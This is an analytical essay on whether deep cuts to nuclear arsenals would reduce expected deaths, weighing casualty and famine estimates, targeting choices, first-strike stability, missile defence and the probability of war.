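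### The case that it could not

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, doubted that leaders could control their forces even if they wanted restraint. LIN's *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1983), a condensation of Ball's paper of the same name, describes the weak points of the American system at the time. The terminals for the hotline to Moscow were in fixed command centres, so an attack on Washington would have cut the line. Airborne command posts were harder to hit but eventually had to land. Nuclear explosions could black out some radio links and damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Ball thought that 2 percent of Soviet warheads would be enough to prevent a coordinated and measured American response.

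According to Eureka Street, he thought control would become untenable only after "several tens of nuclear weapons" had exploded. Before then, leaders would be under pressure to fire their weapons while they could still give the order.

Drell and von Hippel argued that strikes small enough to cause few casualties would achieve little militarily, and that strikes seriously damaging American nuclear forces would kill very large numbers of civilians. A war confined to military targets could therefore put leaders under great pressure to retaliate.

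Kahn and Schelling wrote mainly about what leaders would want to do, and Ball mainly about what they would be able to do, so all three could be right. A war might stop after a few explosions but become uncontrollable after a few dozen, in which case most wars would be either very small or very large. Even an uncontrollable war would probably not use every warhead. Ball expected some submarines to miss their orders and some bombers to be unable to carry out their missions, so broken communications would make a war harder to stop but also harder to fight at full scale. His technical details are more than 40 years old. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the growing vulnerability of other countries' command systems a greater danger than the weaknesses of the American one.

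### Plan A

Plan A is a well-known simulation of a nuclear war that nobody manages to stop. A group at Princeton University created it in 2017, and Glaser (2022) describes a revised version. The scenario begins during a conventional war in Europe, when Russia fires a nuclear warning shot to halt a NATO advance.

| Phase | Warheads | Dead and injured (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shots | One from each side | Not given separately |
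| War in Europe | 300 Russian and about 180 NATO | 2.6 |
| Attacks on nuclear forces | 600 NATO, plus a Russian reply | 3.4 |
| Attacks on cities | 5 to 10 on each of 30 cities per side | 85.3 |

The simulated worst-case war kills 34.1 million people and injures 57.4 million, not counting the effects of fallout. If the Russian reply in the third phase also uses 600 warheads, the war uses between 2,000 and 2,300, or roughly a quarter of the American and Russian stockpiles.

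The order of the attacks matters as much as their number. In Plan A, the 480 warheads used in the European phase kill or injure about 5,400 people each, while the 300 to 600 aimed at cities kill or injure between 140,000 and 280,000 each. The attacks on cities come last and account for 93 percent of the casualties, whereas in McNamara's table the first warheads do the most harm. Stopping a war like Plan A before it reached the cities would spare most of the victims. Having smaller arsenals might not spare them, because a government with few warheads could aim them at cities from the start.

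The simulation is meant to explain how a conventional war could lead to a global nuclear one. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that it is neither a forecast nor the most likely outcome. In RUSI's *US-Russia nuclear war would kill 34 million people within hours* (2019), Sam Dudin, a research fellow at a British defence institute, called the scenario unlikely because the United States has avoided direct conventional war with Russia since 1950 and Russia doesn't want a war with NATO either. This is a good reason to doubt that such a war would start, but it is little help in judging how far one would escalate.

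Glaser also quotes General John Hyten, a former head of the American nuclear forces, as saying that their annual exercise, Global Thunder, "ends the same way every time," with global nuclear war. This is weak evidence of what leaders would do, because the exercise trains the people who would carry out nuclear orders, so its planners may need it to end with the use of nuclear weapons.

### What a cap on the largest wars would save

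No state can explode more warheads than it owns, so a smaller arsenal limits how many the largest wars could use, but it makes no direct difference to a war that would have used only ten.

An invented example using Xia and colleagues' famine figures shows what this means for average deaths. Suppose that 60 percent of nuclear wars use 10 warheads and cause no famine. Another 25 percent use 250 warheads and starve 2,081 million people, and the remaining 15 percent use 4,400 and starve 5,341 million. The average is then:

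0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 2,081 + 0.15 × 5,341 = about 1,321 million deaths

Now suppose that cuts limit any war to 500 warheads, which would starve 2,512 million people. The two smaller kinds of war stay the same, and the average becomes:

0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 2,081 + 0.15 × 2,512 = about 897 million deaths

The cap lowers average deaths by about a third, although it affects fewer than one war in six. The table below shows how the result changes with the probabilities.

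| Chance of 10, 250 and 4,400 warheads | Average deaths without the cap (millions) | Average deaths with the cap (millions) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 5,341 | 2,512 | 53% |
| 80%, 0%, 20% | 1,068 | 502 | 53% |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 1,321 | 897 | 32% |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 273 | 217 | 21% |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 832 | 832 | 0% |

The chance of a very small war does not affect the percentage of deaths the cap prevents, because such wars add no famine deaths with or without it. The cap prevents 53 percent of deaths whether every war is enormous or only one in five is and the rest are tiny, though it saves fewer people when large wars are rarer. Medium-sized wars lower the percentage because they cause a famine without reaching the cap. If Ball was right that a war would run out of control after a few dozen explosions, medium-sized wars would be uncommon and a cap would prevent a large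 share of the deaths.

The example assumes that a cut doesn't affect wars that would use fewer warheads than the cap. If leaders tend to fire a certain share of their warheads, a cut would also shrink medium-sized wars, and the example understates the benefit.

The cap also applies to warheads that explode, so stockpiles could be larger than the cap. With the losses assumed earlier, two states with a combined 2,000 to 2,600 warheads would explode 500 of them. But a government with a smaller stockpile might deploy a larger share of it, so nobody could rely on that ratio.

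### Forecasts of how large a war would be

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops to estimate how a crisis between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. Thirty-six forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts took part. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of each step from there to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by a factor of 10²⁰.

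Participants agreed more about what would follow the first use of nuclear weapons. In about two-thirds of cases, a participant thought the war was most likely to stop after the adversary had used nuclear weapons in its region. They thought it less likely to stop after American nuclear use, and least likely to reach an American state. This supports Kahn and Schelling to some extent. But almost any explosion outside the attacker's territory counted as nuclear use, even one over empty ocean, and participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for nuclear use to begin. Many of these limited wars might therefore kill nobody, and restraint is easier to expect after a demonstration than after the destruction of a city.

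In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert saw a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster saw a 1 percent chance. If they knew that a state would deliberately explode a nuclear weapon by 2030, other than in a test, the median expert would multiply the risk by 4 and the median superforecaster by 6.7.

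The experts' answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe after a deliberate attack, and the superforecasters' answers imply 7 percent. These figures are rough because multiplying one median by another isn't strictly valid, but they suggest that most respondents expected a first attack to stay far below an all-out war. According to both groups, the risk would be three times as high if leaders launched the attack by mistake, believing they were already under attack.

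These forecasts are about deaths, as are those in a newer article, Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. They don't give the number of warheads, which a cap would limit.

### Grilo's estimate and its critics

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for ALLFED, started from forecasts of the number of explosions. He took them in 2023 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. They implied a 32 percent chance of at least one nuclear attack before 2050. If one happened, they implied a 39 percent chance of more than 100 explosions and an 11 percent chance of more than 1,000.

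Grilo fitted a probability curve to these figures. On that curve, half of all nuclear wars involve about 35 explosions or fewer, but the average is 342, because a few wars are much larger. The largest tenth, with at least 1,070 explosions each, account for about 63 percent of all expected explosions. Limiting every war to 1,070 explosions would leave nine wars in ten unchanged but reduce expected explosions by 31 percent.

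To estimate famine deaths, Grilo assumed that about a fifth of the warheads would hit cities. For soot, he derived one result from Toon's group and another from the Los Alamos scientists, which differed by a factor of 68, and used their geometric mean (the square root of their product). On these assumptions, famine caused by cooling after a war with at least 1,070 explosions would kill an average of 392 million people, or 4.4 percent of humanity. Allowing for the chance that no such war happens, he expected 12.9 million famine deaths before 2050, or about half a million a year.

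That is only 2 percent of the 630 million deaths Grilo derived from earlier work by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. Rodriguez's estimate applies to any nuclear war between the United States and Russia, even one with a single explosion, while Grilo counts famine deaths only in the largest tenth of wars. This difference alone makes Grilo's figure about ten times lower. Grilo also expected far fewer deaths in a large war, though he thought a nuclear war of some kind was more likely.

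Grilo assumed for simplicity that cooling would cause no famine deaths below 1,070 explosions, so in his model a cap at that number would prevent all of them. This result follows from the assumption and is not evidence that such a threshold exists.

David Denkenberger, who with Pearce proposed the limit of 100 warheads per country, objected to this assumption. He expected even a little soot to kill some people, because many are already short of food. He also thought that cold weather would itself make countries stop trading, and that without better preparation a large war could starve about 25 percent of humanity. Grilo agreed that his model understates deaths from small amounts of soot, but he thought this made little difference to the total.

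The Metaculus forecasts also differ from Grilo's estimates in opposite directions. Users gave a 45 percent chance that a war with 1,000 explosions would kill more than 4 billion people, which is far more pessimistic than Grilo's estimate. But their answers to a separate question about the number of explosions implied smaller wars. Grilo's curve gives a 5 percent chance that a war, once begun, would involve more than about 1,810 explosions, while the users' answers implied the same chance of exceeding only about a third of that number. If those answers are closer to the truth, wars large enough for a cap of 1,070 to make any difference would be rarer than Grilo estimated.

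## What a smaller arsenal would be aimed at

The example of a cap on the largest wars was based on the assumption that a warhead does the same harm whether it comes from a large arsenal or a small one. That depends on the targets staying the same, which is the third premise of the threshold argument. A government with thousands of warheads can aim most of them at missile silos, air bases and command posts, many of them far from any city. If it keeps only a couple of hundred, it may be able to threaten only cities or industry, and each warhead would then kill many more people.

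### Why the number of warheads affects the targets

Counterforce attacks require many warheads. Silos can survive all but a very close explosion, so planners usually assign two warheads to each. Russia had 360 silos in 2001, and attacking all of them would have taken 720 warheads. An attacker with 200 warheads could have hit at most 100 silos this way, leaving 260 able to fire back. Cities require fewer warheads because they are large, immobile and unprotected. About 50 powerful warheads would have been enough to threaten a quarter of Russia's population.

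States seem to follow this logic. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Planning for the Unthinkable*, observe that countries with counterforce plans typically have larger and more capable arsenals, while those with small arsenals might prioritize cities. Governments keep their target lists secret, so this is partly an inference from the weapons they buy.

The choice of targets also determines how many warheads a country needs. *Ending Nuclear Counterforce*, a 2009 essay from the Federation of American Scientists, says that the American military resists cuts as the total approaches 1,000 warheads because it could no longer carry out its missions. The essay agrees that such cuts would rule out those missions, so it concludes that they must be dropped first. American guidance from 2024 still calls for counterforce capabilities and rules out relying on countervalue targeting or minimum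 deterrence.

A deep cut need not push planners towards targeting cities if the enemy's forces shrink too. Thousands of targets dropped out of American plans when the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union collapsed. The pressure to target cities is greatest when one side cuts alone or its rivals build more silos. Payne (2023) notes that the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press recommended adding population to American targets in a paper about facing both Russia and China. The opposing school, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) describes it, would threaten an opponent's military forces and "tools of power" and avoid deliberately targeting cities.

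### How many people an attack on nuclear forces would kill

In their 2001 study, McKinzie and colleagues also simulated an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces with 1,289 warheads. The attack uses 720 warheads against silos and the rest against mobile-missile bases, ports, airfields, warhead stores, weapons plants and communications sites. It lasts half an hour, severely damages more than 90 percent of the silos and kills 8 to 12 million people.

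Most of the deaths are from fallout, because many of the warheads explode at ground level. Lethal fallout covers more than 775,000 square kilometres, an area larger than France and the United Kingdom combined. The strikes on silos account for about half of the dead and injured.

The attack kills between 6,000 and 9,000 people per warhead. The same study also models an attack on Russian cities with 150 warheads, less than an eighth as many. That attack kills 31.5 million people in the standard blast model, about three times the first attack's total.

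The counterforce figure would have been higher if the simulated attack had not avoided some cities. McKinzie and colleagues identified 175 suitable command and communications targets but attacked only 97, leaving out those with more than 10,000 people within 5 kilometres. Moscow contains 87 of the 362 command and communications sites in their database. An attacker trying to stop Russia's leaders from giving orders might well hit Moscow.

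Daugherty and colleagues isolated the effect of targeting by comparing three simulated attacks, each with about 100 one-megaton warheads exploding in the air. One attack was on the centres of the 100 largest American urban areas, one on 101 weapons factories, and one on 99 strategic nuclear sites. The nuclear sites were 34 bases for bombers and refuelling aircraft, 16 naval bases, 9 weapon stores, and 40 command, communications and early-warning sites. The table gives deaths in millions.

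| Targets | Standard blast model | Fire radius of 8 km | Fire radius of 12 km | Fire radius of 15 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centres | 14 | 23 | 42 | 56 |
| Weapons factories | 11 | 17 | 29 | 38 |
| Strategic nuclear sites | 3 | 6 | 11 | 19 |

Aiming at factories instead of city centres lowers deaths by only a fifth to a third, because most factories were in large urban areas such as Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles. Aiming at the nuclear sites lowers deaths by two-thirds to four-fifths. Millions still die, because bombers were based outside Sacramento, refuelling aircraft outside Chicago and command posts in Washington.

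The list of nuclear sites leaves out missile silos. Daugherty and colleagues included them in a larger hypothetical attack on 1,215 targets, which would use about 2,840 warheads and kill 13 to 34 million people. That is about 5,000 to 12,000 deaths per warhead, compared with 30,000 to 190,000 in the attack on the 99 sites. Most of the warheads in the larger attack are aimed at silos, where each adds relatively few deaths. A planner who responded to a cut by no longer targeting silos, while still targeting bases and command posts, could therefore use 96 percent fewer warheads and still cause a quarter to half of the deaths.

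Kristensen and colleagues call the difference between counterforce and countervalue targeting "largely academic" in humanitarian terms, because both would kill millions and many military targets are in or near cities. The American results support this for factories and some bases. But in the Russian simulations, a warhead aimed at a city kills more than 20 times as many people as the average warhead in the counterforce attack.

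### Rodriguez's models of a war between Russia and the United States

In 2019, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, whose work Grilo later used, combined both kinds of attack in two models, one estimating direct deaths and the other estimating soot and famine.

In Rodriguez's models, the war begins with attacks on nuclear forces, using about 1,300 American warheads and 1,100 Russian ones. She estimates that these attacks would kill between 14 and 28 million people, including some in Britain and France. To get this range, she scaled earlier estimates, including those from the two counterforce studies above, in proportion to the number of warheads.

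Either side may then attack cities. Rodriguez put the chance that Russia would do so at 40 percent (range 7 to 81 percent) and the chance that the United States would at 25 percent (range 5 to 59 percent). She thought both governments would usually hold back, because attacking cities is illegal, invites retaliation in kind and does little to disarm the enemy. But a government might attack cities out of rage or as a last resort, and it would have less reason to aim at silos the enemy had already emptied.

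An attack on cities could involve from one warhead to more than a thousand. On average, a Russian attack would use about 230 warheads and kill about 48 million people in the United States, while an American attack would use about 280 and kill about 56 million people in Russia. After weighting these figures by the chance of each attack, Rodriguez expected the whole war to cause 51 million direct deaths (range 30 to 75 million) and produce about 31 Tg of soot (range 14 to 68 Tg).

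The table below compares that estimate with wars in which both sides aim only at nuclear forces or only at cities. The last column interpolates between the famine results of Xia and colleagues, assuming that trade stops and all the soot reaches the stratosphere.

| Targets | Warheads | Direct deaths (millions) | Soot (Tg) | Famine deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces only | about 2,400 | about 20 | 8.8 | about 490 |
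| Rodriguez's weighted estimate | about 2,560 | 51 | 31 | about 1,700 |
| Cities only | about 510 | 104 | 79 | about 3,400 |

The war against cities uses about a fifth as many warheads as the war against nuclear forces, but it directly kills five times as many people and produces nine times as much soot. In this comparison, targeting matters more than the number of warheads. The estimated chance of attacks on cities is based largely on Rodriguez's judgement.

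Strikes on cities produce more soot than strikes on remote targets such as silos because cities contain more fuel. Rodriguez assumed that the land around remote targets holds 0.3 to 5.5 kilograms of fuel per square metre, compared with about 180 in American cities and 120 in Russian ones. The city figures came from work by Toon and colleagues on the most densely populated places and are far above the National Academies' averages for American cities, so the difference may be overstated. Even when both sides aim only at nuclear forces, most of the soot comes from cities, with about 2.6 Tg from Moscow and Washington and about 5 Tg from military sites in or near other cities.

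Rodriguez's first versions gave lower estimates of 35 million direct deaths and 20 Tg of soot. After readers criticized them, she allowed for several warheads on the largest cities, improved how the models handled wars of different sizes, and added soot from military targets near cities. She also corrected errors in her formulas. The estimated chance of more than 50 Tg of soot rose from just under 1 percent to 11 percent.

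Rodriguez expected the famine to kill 5.5 billion people, more than three times the figure in the table. She had only a handful of earlier studies to work from, and Xia and colleagues have since modeled harvests and food supplies in much more detail, so the lower figure is better supported.

One critic objected that American target categories had hardly changed since the 1970s and still included leaders and industry, which are often in cities. Kristensen and colleagues give this objection some support, because they think a 1991 list of categories (nuclear forces, leadership, other military forces and war-supporting industry) is still largely accurate. An American attack that followed official policy could therefore burn more cities than Rodriguez assumed.

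### Whether a small force could spare cities

Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009), in *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, proposed that the United States use nuclear weapons only to retaliate for a nuclear attack. It would aim them at industry that matters to a modern economy, such as refineries and power plants, rather than at missile silos or cities. This force would need 1,000 warheads at first and a few hundred later.

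They tested the idea on 12 Russian sites: three oil refineries, three steelworks, two aluminium plants, a nickel plant and three power plants. Although the warheads explode high enough to avoid local fallout, a dozen of typical yield can kill or injure more than a million people. That is over 80,000 casualties per warhead, compared with about 8,500 to 13,000 in the simulated attack on Russia's nuclear forces. The plan would still save lives because it would use far fewer warheads.

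Planners could reduce the harm further by choosing sites carefully. Striking the refinery at Omsk would kill or injure roughly a hundred times as many people as striking the power plant at Berezovskoye, so planners could drop Omsk. Smaller warheads would also help, because a 3-kiloton warhead can start fires only within about 900 metres, compared with up to 7.6 kilometres for a 300-kiloton one. But the smaller warhead severely damages industrial buildings only within about 300 metres, so a large plant might require several.

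An older simulation suggests that such a force could still do enormous economic damage. Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich describe an attack from *The Effects of Nuclear War* in which 73 warheads destroy 73 percent of Soviet refining capacity. The attack kills between 836,000 and 1,458,000 people, although the planners did not try to limit deaths. It is harder to judge whether threatening such losses would deter an enemy as effectively as threatening its cities.

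Kristensen and colleagues describe a related option, aiming only at conventional forces and the industry that supports them, which would also need fewer warheads than counterforce. But the attack on American weapons factories shows how deadly striking industry with large warheads could be, so the number of lives saved would depend on excluding urban factories or using much lower yields.

The law of armed conflict gives governments another reason to avoid targeting cities. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and requires that harm to them from other attacks be proportionate to the military objective. American policy is to follow the law, but it allows attacks on military targets that kill many civilians. Official guidance from 1974 acknowledged that attacks on approved targets might still do "substantial damage to residential structures and populations."

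Officials can also rename a category of targets without changing what is in it. In 2003 and 2004, when many military lawyers considered countervalue targeting illegal, U.S. Strategic Command proposed calling it "critical infrastructure targeting". According to Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich, other commands objected and the Joint Staff deleted the section from the document. A legal rule would save more lives if it limited the expected civilian deaths from an attack, whatever the target was called.

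Sagan thought nobody could verify a promise to spare cities, and an enemy might not believe one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study*, the 2009 proposal immediately met a similar problem when Pravda reported that the United States was already redirecting its missiles at 12 Russian economic sites. Other governments with small arsenals might not promise to spare cities at all.

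Giving up counterforce weapons could still reduce the danger, because it would remove what an article in War on the Rocks sees as one reason for Russia or China to fire first. It could also make cuts easier for the other side. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, Russia wants 100 warheads to survive an American attack that would destroy 90 percent of them, so it must start with 1,000. If the United States could no longer make that attack, 100 might be enough.

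### When a cut could raise the death toll

A cut can raise the death toll through targeting only if an attack with the larger arsenal was likely to spare cities. Large arsenals have sometimes been aimed at cities. Burr (2023) reports a 1961 estimate that a full American attack on Soviet cities, government centres and nuclear forces would kill about 108 million people. An attack using only the smaller force on alert would still have caused about 80 million casualties. Since that plan already targeted cities, a cut could hardly have made the targeting worse.

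A simple example shows how much the targeting would have to change. Suppose that an attack on Russia's nuclear forces kills 10 million people and an attack on its cities kills 31.5 million. A large arsenal always attacks the forces and has a chance p of also attacking the cities. A small arsenal can attack only the cities, and does so with a chance s. Average deaths if war comes are then:

Large arsenal: 10 million + p × 31.5 million

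Small arsenal: s × 31.5 million

The small arsenal causes more deaths if s exceeds p by more than 10/31.5, or about 32 percentage points. With Rodriguez's 25 percent for p, s would have to exceed 57 percent. This assumes both arsenals would do equal damage to cities. If the larger one could kill twice as many people there, s would have to exceed 82 percent.

A cut could more easily increase deaths once famine is counted, because attacks on cities produce far more soot than attacks on silos. Suppose that either both sides attack cities or neither does, and that each city attack is the same size before and after the cut. On the soot and famine figures in the table above, raising the chance of city attacks from 25 to about 38 percent would then be enough to increase famine deaths. The chance would have to rise further if less soot reached the stratosphere or the smaller arsenals could burn fewer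 cities.

The risk is therefore greatest when a cut leaves too few warheads for counterforce but enough to destroy many cities, and the government responds by aiming at them. An arsenal of a few hundred warheads fits that description. According to the threshold argument, this is also the size at which cuts would start to save many lives. If the government adopted the 2009 plan and kept to it in a war, a cut to that size could lower deaths sharply.

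## Whether smaller arsenals make nuclear war more or less likely

The fourth premise of the threshold argument, that a cut leaves the probability of war unchanged, could be wrong in either direction. A cut might make war more likely, because a government with fewer warheads might deter its enemies less well or offer them an easier target. It might also make war less likely, because the government might frighten its enemies less and have fewer weapons to lose control of.

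### The break-even rule

A cut lowers expected deaths whenever the probability of war grows by a smaller factor than the average death toll shrinks:

Probability after ÷ probability before < deaths per war before ÷ deaths per war after

The table below applies this rule to several estimates of deaths, in millions.

| Cut | Deaths per war before | Deaths per war after | Rise in probability that cancels the gain |
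|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 delivered warheads to 800 (McNamara, direct deaths) | 118 | 94 | 26% |
| A cap of 500 on a mixture of small, medium and large wars (invented example) | 1,321 | 897 | 47% |
| 4,400 warheads to 500 (Xia and colleagues, famine deaths) | 5,341 | 2,512 | 113% |
| The same, with a tenth as much soot | about 870 | about 250 | about 250% |

When the damage curve is flatter, a smaller rise in the probability of war is enough to cancel the benefit of cuts. Anyone who accepts the first premise therefore has more reason to worry about the fourth.

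The rule assumes that any additional wars would be as deadly, on average, as the rest, which may not be true. In the mixed example, with a 1 percent chance of war each year, the cap lowers expected famine deaths from 13.2 million to 9.0 million a year. If the cap also doubled the chance of war, but only by adding ten-warhead wars that cause no famine, expected famine deaths would stay at 9.0 million a year.

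Nobody can measure the probability of war precisely enough to detect a rise of 26 percent, or even 113 percent. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes a 2005 survey that asked 79 experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. President Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at no more than one in a hundred.

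The historical record doesn't help much either. Arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986 without a nuclear war. But even if the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would be a 67 percent chance of going 40 years without one. At 1.26 percent a year, the chance would still be 60 percent. The case for or against the fourth premise therefore has to rest mainly on how a cut might change what leaders do.

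### Whether leaders would fear a smaller war less

Making nuclear war less destructive might make it more likely, because deterrence works through fear. Scouras asks whether we are sure that we want to reduce the risk of nuclear war at all, since deterrence depends on the danger that any use of nuclear weapons could grow into a catastrophe.

Arsenal cuts that make a nuclear war less deadly could still raise expected deaths if they made war sufficiently more likely. Suppose the probability of war varies as 1/D^e, where D is deaths per war and e measures how strongly leaders respond to the death toll. Expected deaths then vary as D^(1−e). If e is 0, leaders ignore the death toll, so the probability of war stays the same. If e is 0.5, halving the death toll raises the probability of war by 41 percent but still lowers expected deaths by 29 percent. Cuts raise expected deaths only if e is greater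 than 1, meaning that the probability of war rises by a larger factor than the death toll falls.

Leaders' behaviour suggests a much weaker response. The Carnegie Endowment's *Deterrence During Disarmament* (2011), which summarises a discussion with James Acton about his book of that name, reports his view that political leaders have not distinguished between better and worse outcomes of a nuclear war and seem to have regarded any exchange as devastating. He also thought a small number of American weapons probably helped deter the Soviet Union from escalating during the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49.

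The deaths a cut would prevent also differ from the deaths that leaders fear. Reducing the soot from 150 Tg to 47 Tg would save much of India's food but far less of Russia's or America's, according to Xia and colleagues' figures. Russian and American leaders would therefore have nearly as much to fear for their own people. Scouras reports that the American Department of Defense doesn't consider nuclear winter in its planning, so the prospect of a smaller famine could hardly make its planners bolder.

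This objection is hard to combine with the threshold argument. If the warheads removed would have added few deaths, a war would still be almost as terrible as before, and leaders would have almost as much reason to avoid it. The objection is stronger against cuts that leave only a few dozen warheads, because each one removed at that level makes a large difference to the countries at war.

Some supporters of large arsenals also worry that weaker nuclear deterrence would bring back great conventional wars like those of the twentieth century. They often cite a chart, printed in the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, showing that war deaths fell sharply after 1945 as a share of the world's population. Scouras describes a reanalysis by Ice and colleagues, who could not reproduce the chart from its stated source and found that it combined incompatible data and grouped the years into periods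 of unequal length. In their corrected version, the share of people killed each year since 1945 is similar to that in many earlier periods, and lulls typically follow major wars. The chart is therefore not good evidence that nuclear weapons reduced war deaths, but the reanalysis does not settle whether they have prevented any wars.

A different theory, the stability-instability paradox, predicts more conventional conflict when neither side can disarm the other, because both may then feel free to fight with ordinary weapons. In a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) tested this theory on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. They counted a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Moving from an unstable pair to a stable one was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability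 of a military dispute, even after they controlled for other influences. There were only 46 disputes, and these included threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

Taken at face value, a 950 percent increase means that stability makes disputes 10.5 times as likely. Stability would then lower the probability of nuclear war only if it reduced each dispute's chance of turning nuclear by a factor of more than 10.5. But Kroenig and Trager compared states that could reach each other with states that could not. A deep cut that left both states able to retaliate would not change their classification, so the comparison is a poor guide to a cut from thousands of warheads to hundreds.

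### Which forces an enemy could destroy

A more serious worry is that a small force would be easier to destroy in a first strike, which would give both sides a reason to fire early in a crisis.

In the hypothetical exchange below, two states have identical forces and one attacks the other without warning. The attacker aims two warheads at each missile silo until it runs out of warheads. Each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, so 9 percent of the silos attacked survive. The attacker can't find submarines at sea. In the last column, the attacker also has a missile defence that can stop 50 warheads.

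| Each side's force | Warheads before | Attacker's warheads afterwards | Victim's warheads afterwards | Victim's warheads that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 silos, five warheads per missile | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 40 |
| 40 silos, five warheads per missile | 200 | 120 | 18 | 0 |
| 200 silos, one warhead per missile | 200 | 0 | 109 | 59 |
| 80 silos, one warhead per missile, and 120 warheads at sea | 200 | 40 | 127 | 77 |

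If both states go from 1,000 warheads to 200 by scrapping four-fifths of their missiles, the victim of a first strike is left with 18 warheads instead of 90. If they keep all the missiles and take four of the five warheads off each one, the victim is left with 109, more than before the cut.

The difference comes from how many warheads the attacker destroys for each one it uses. Against missiles with five warheads, the attacker uses two warheads to destroy 4.55 on average. Against missiles with one, it uses two to destroy 0.91, so it depletes its own arsenal faster than its victim's. Even if it sent one warhead to each of the 200 silos, it would leave 60 intact and have no warheads left to threaten with.

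The superpowers faced a version of this problem in the early 1980s. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985) reports that the Soviet Union had enough accurate warheads on its land-based missiles to aim two at every American missile silo. The United States could not do the same, because it had fewer such warheads and faced more silos. The strategist Paul Nitze feared an outcome like the one in the first row of the table, in which an American president would not dare to retaliate against an attacker that still had most of its weapons. Critics such as Richard Garwin replied that Soviet leaders could never count on such restraint. Leitenberg thought that most published estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated, because they ignored unreliable missiles and how hard it would be to coordinate a huge attack. A presidential commission concluded in 1983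 that vulnerable silos mattered little as long as other parts of the force, such as submarines, could survive.

Scouras measures deterrence by the number of warheads that would reach their targets in a retaliatory strike rather than by the size of the arsenal. On an ordinary day under the New START limits, fewer than half of the available American warheads were ready for rapid launch or safe from attack.

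The way governments carry out a cut can also weaken the remaining force. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) criticized proposals to store warheads away from their missiles to slow any launch. The United States had spread out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy warhead could destroy more than one. Storing the warheads together would undo that protection, and an enemy could disable the force by hitting the missiles, the storage sites or the roads between them.

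### Missile defence and a third nuclear power

A missile defence that could do little against a full attack may stop most of the warheads that survive a first strike. In the table, a defence that stops 50 warheads would stop 5 percent of a 1,000-warhead force that fires first, but all of the 18 warheads left in the second row. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, cite the physicist George Lewis, who concluded that missile defences would make cuts below 500 warheads unstable for the largest powers unless governments limited the defences too. The effect depends on how capable the enemy believes the defence to be, so even one that wouldn't work could lead the enemy to keep more warheads.

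American plans have made this problem worse. Earlier policy aimed defences of the American homeland mainly at small arsenals such as North Korea's. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield, now called Golden Dome, that would also defend against major powers and would include interceptors in space. The shield is unfinished in 2026, but Russian and Chinese planners have to choose forces that will last for decades, and they can't assume it will fail.

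A third large arsenal adds another difficulty, because matching each rival separately would no longer guarantee a state's safety. Suppose three states each have 200 single-warhead missiles in silos. Two of them acting together could aim two warheads at every silo of the third and leave it with 18 missiles. But if each state had the force in the last row of the table, two attackers would still leave the third with 127 warheads, because they could not find its submarines.

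When the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond U.S.-Russia Arms Control* appeared in 2010, China's arsenal was much smaller, and some American strategists feared that if the United States cut its own to a few hundred warheads, China would race to match it. The essay asked why equality at low numbers should be dangerous when equality between the superpowers at high numbers had not been, and suggested that the danger might lie in two states combining against one. It quoted the historian Lawrence Freedman, who thought that a first strike would matter more when forces were small but saw no reason to expect danger just because numbers fell below some threshold. In his view, leaders would consider using nuclear weapons only when relations had already reached breaking point.

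China has since expanded its arsenal without any deep American cut to encourage it. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2023 that China had added 60 warheads in a year, an increase of 17 percent, which implies a total of about 410. By the start of 2026 it had about 620. Inkstick's *After New START, How Many Nuclear Weapons Is Enough?* argues that even an equal Chinese arsenal would not threaten America's ability to retaliate, because American forces are widely spread and submarines are very hard to find. On that view, having forces that can survive an attack matters more to the United States than having more warheads, and China's growth is a weaker reason to refuse cuts than it appears from the totals, at least for a country with submarines as good as America's.

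### Hidden warheads and rebuilding

Cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. Twenty hidden warheads equal 0.5 percent of an arsenal of 4,000 and 4 percent of one of 500, and they would give a decisive advantage over a country that has none. The advantage is still small when each side has 200 single-warhead missiles. If the attacker in the exchange secretly had 20 more of these missiles, the victim would keep about 100 warheads instead of 109.

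Schelling argued that if all nuclear weapons were eliminated, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." Governments would still know how to make the weapons, and enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. He expected every former nuclear power to keep plans for rebuilding its weapons at short notice and for attacking its rivals' facilities. At the start of a war, or when one seemed likely, they would race to rebuild. The first to finish could bomb the others' factories or demand their surrender.

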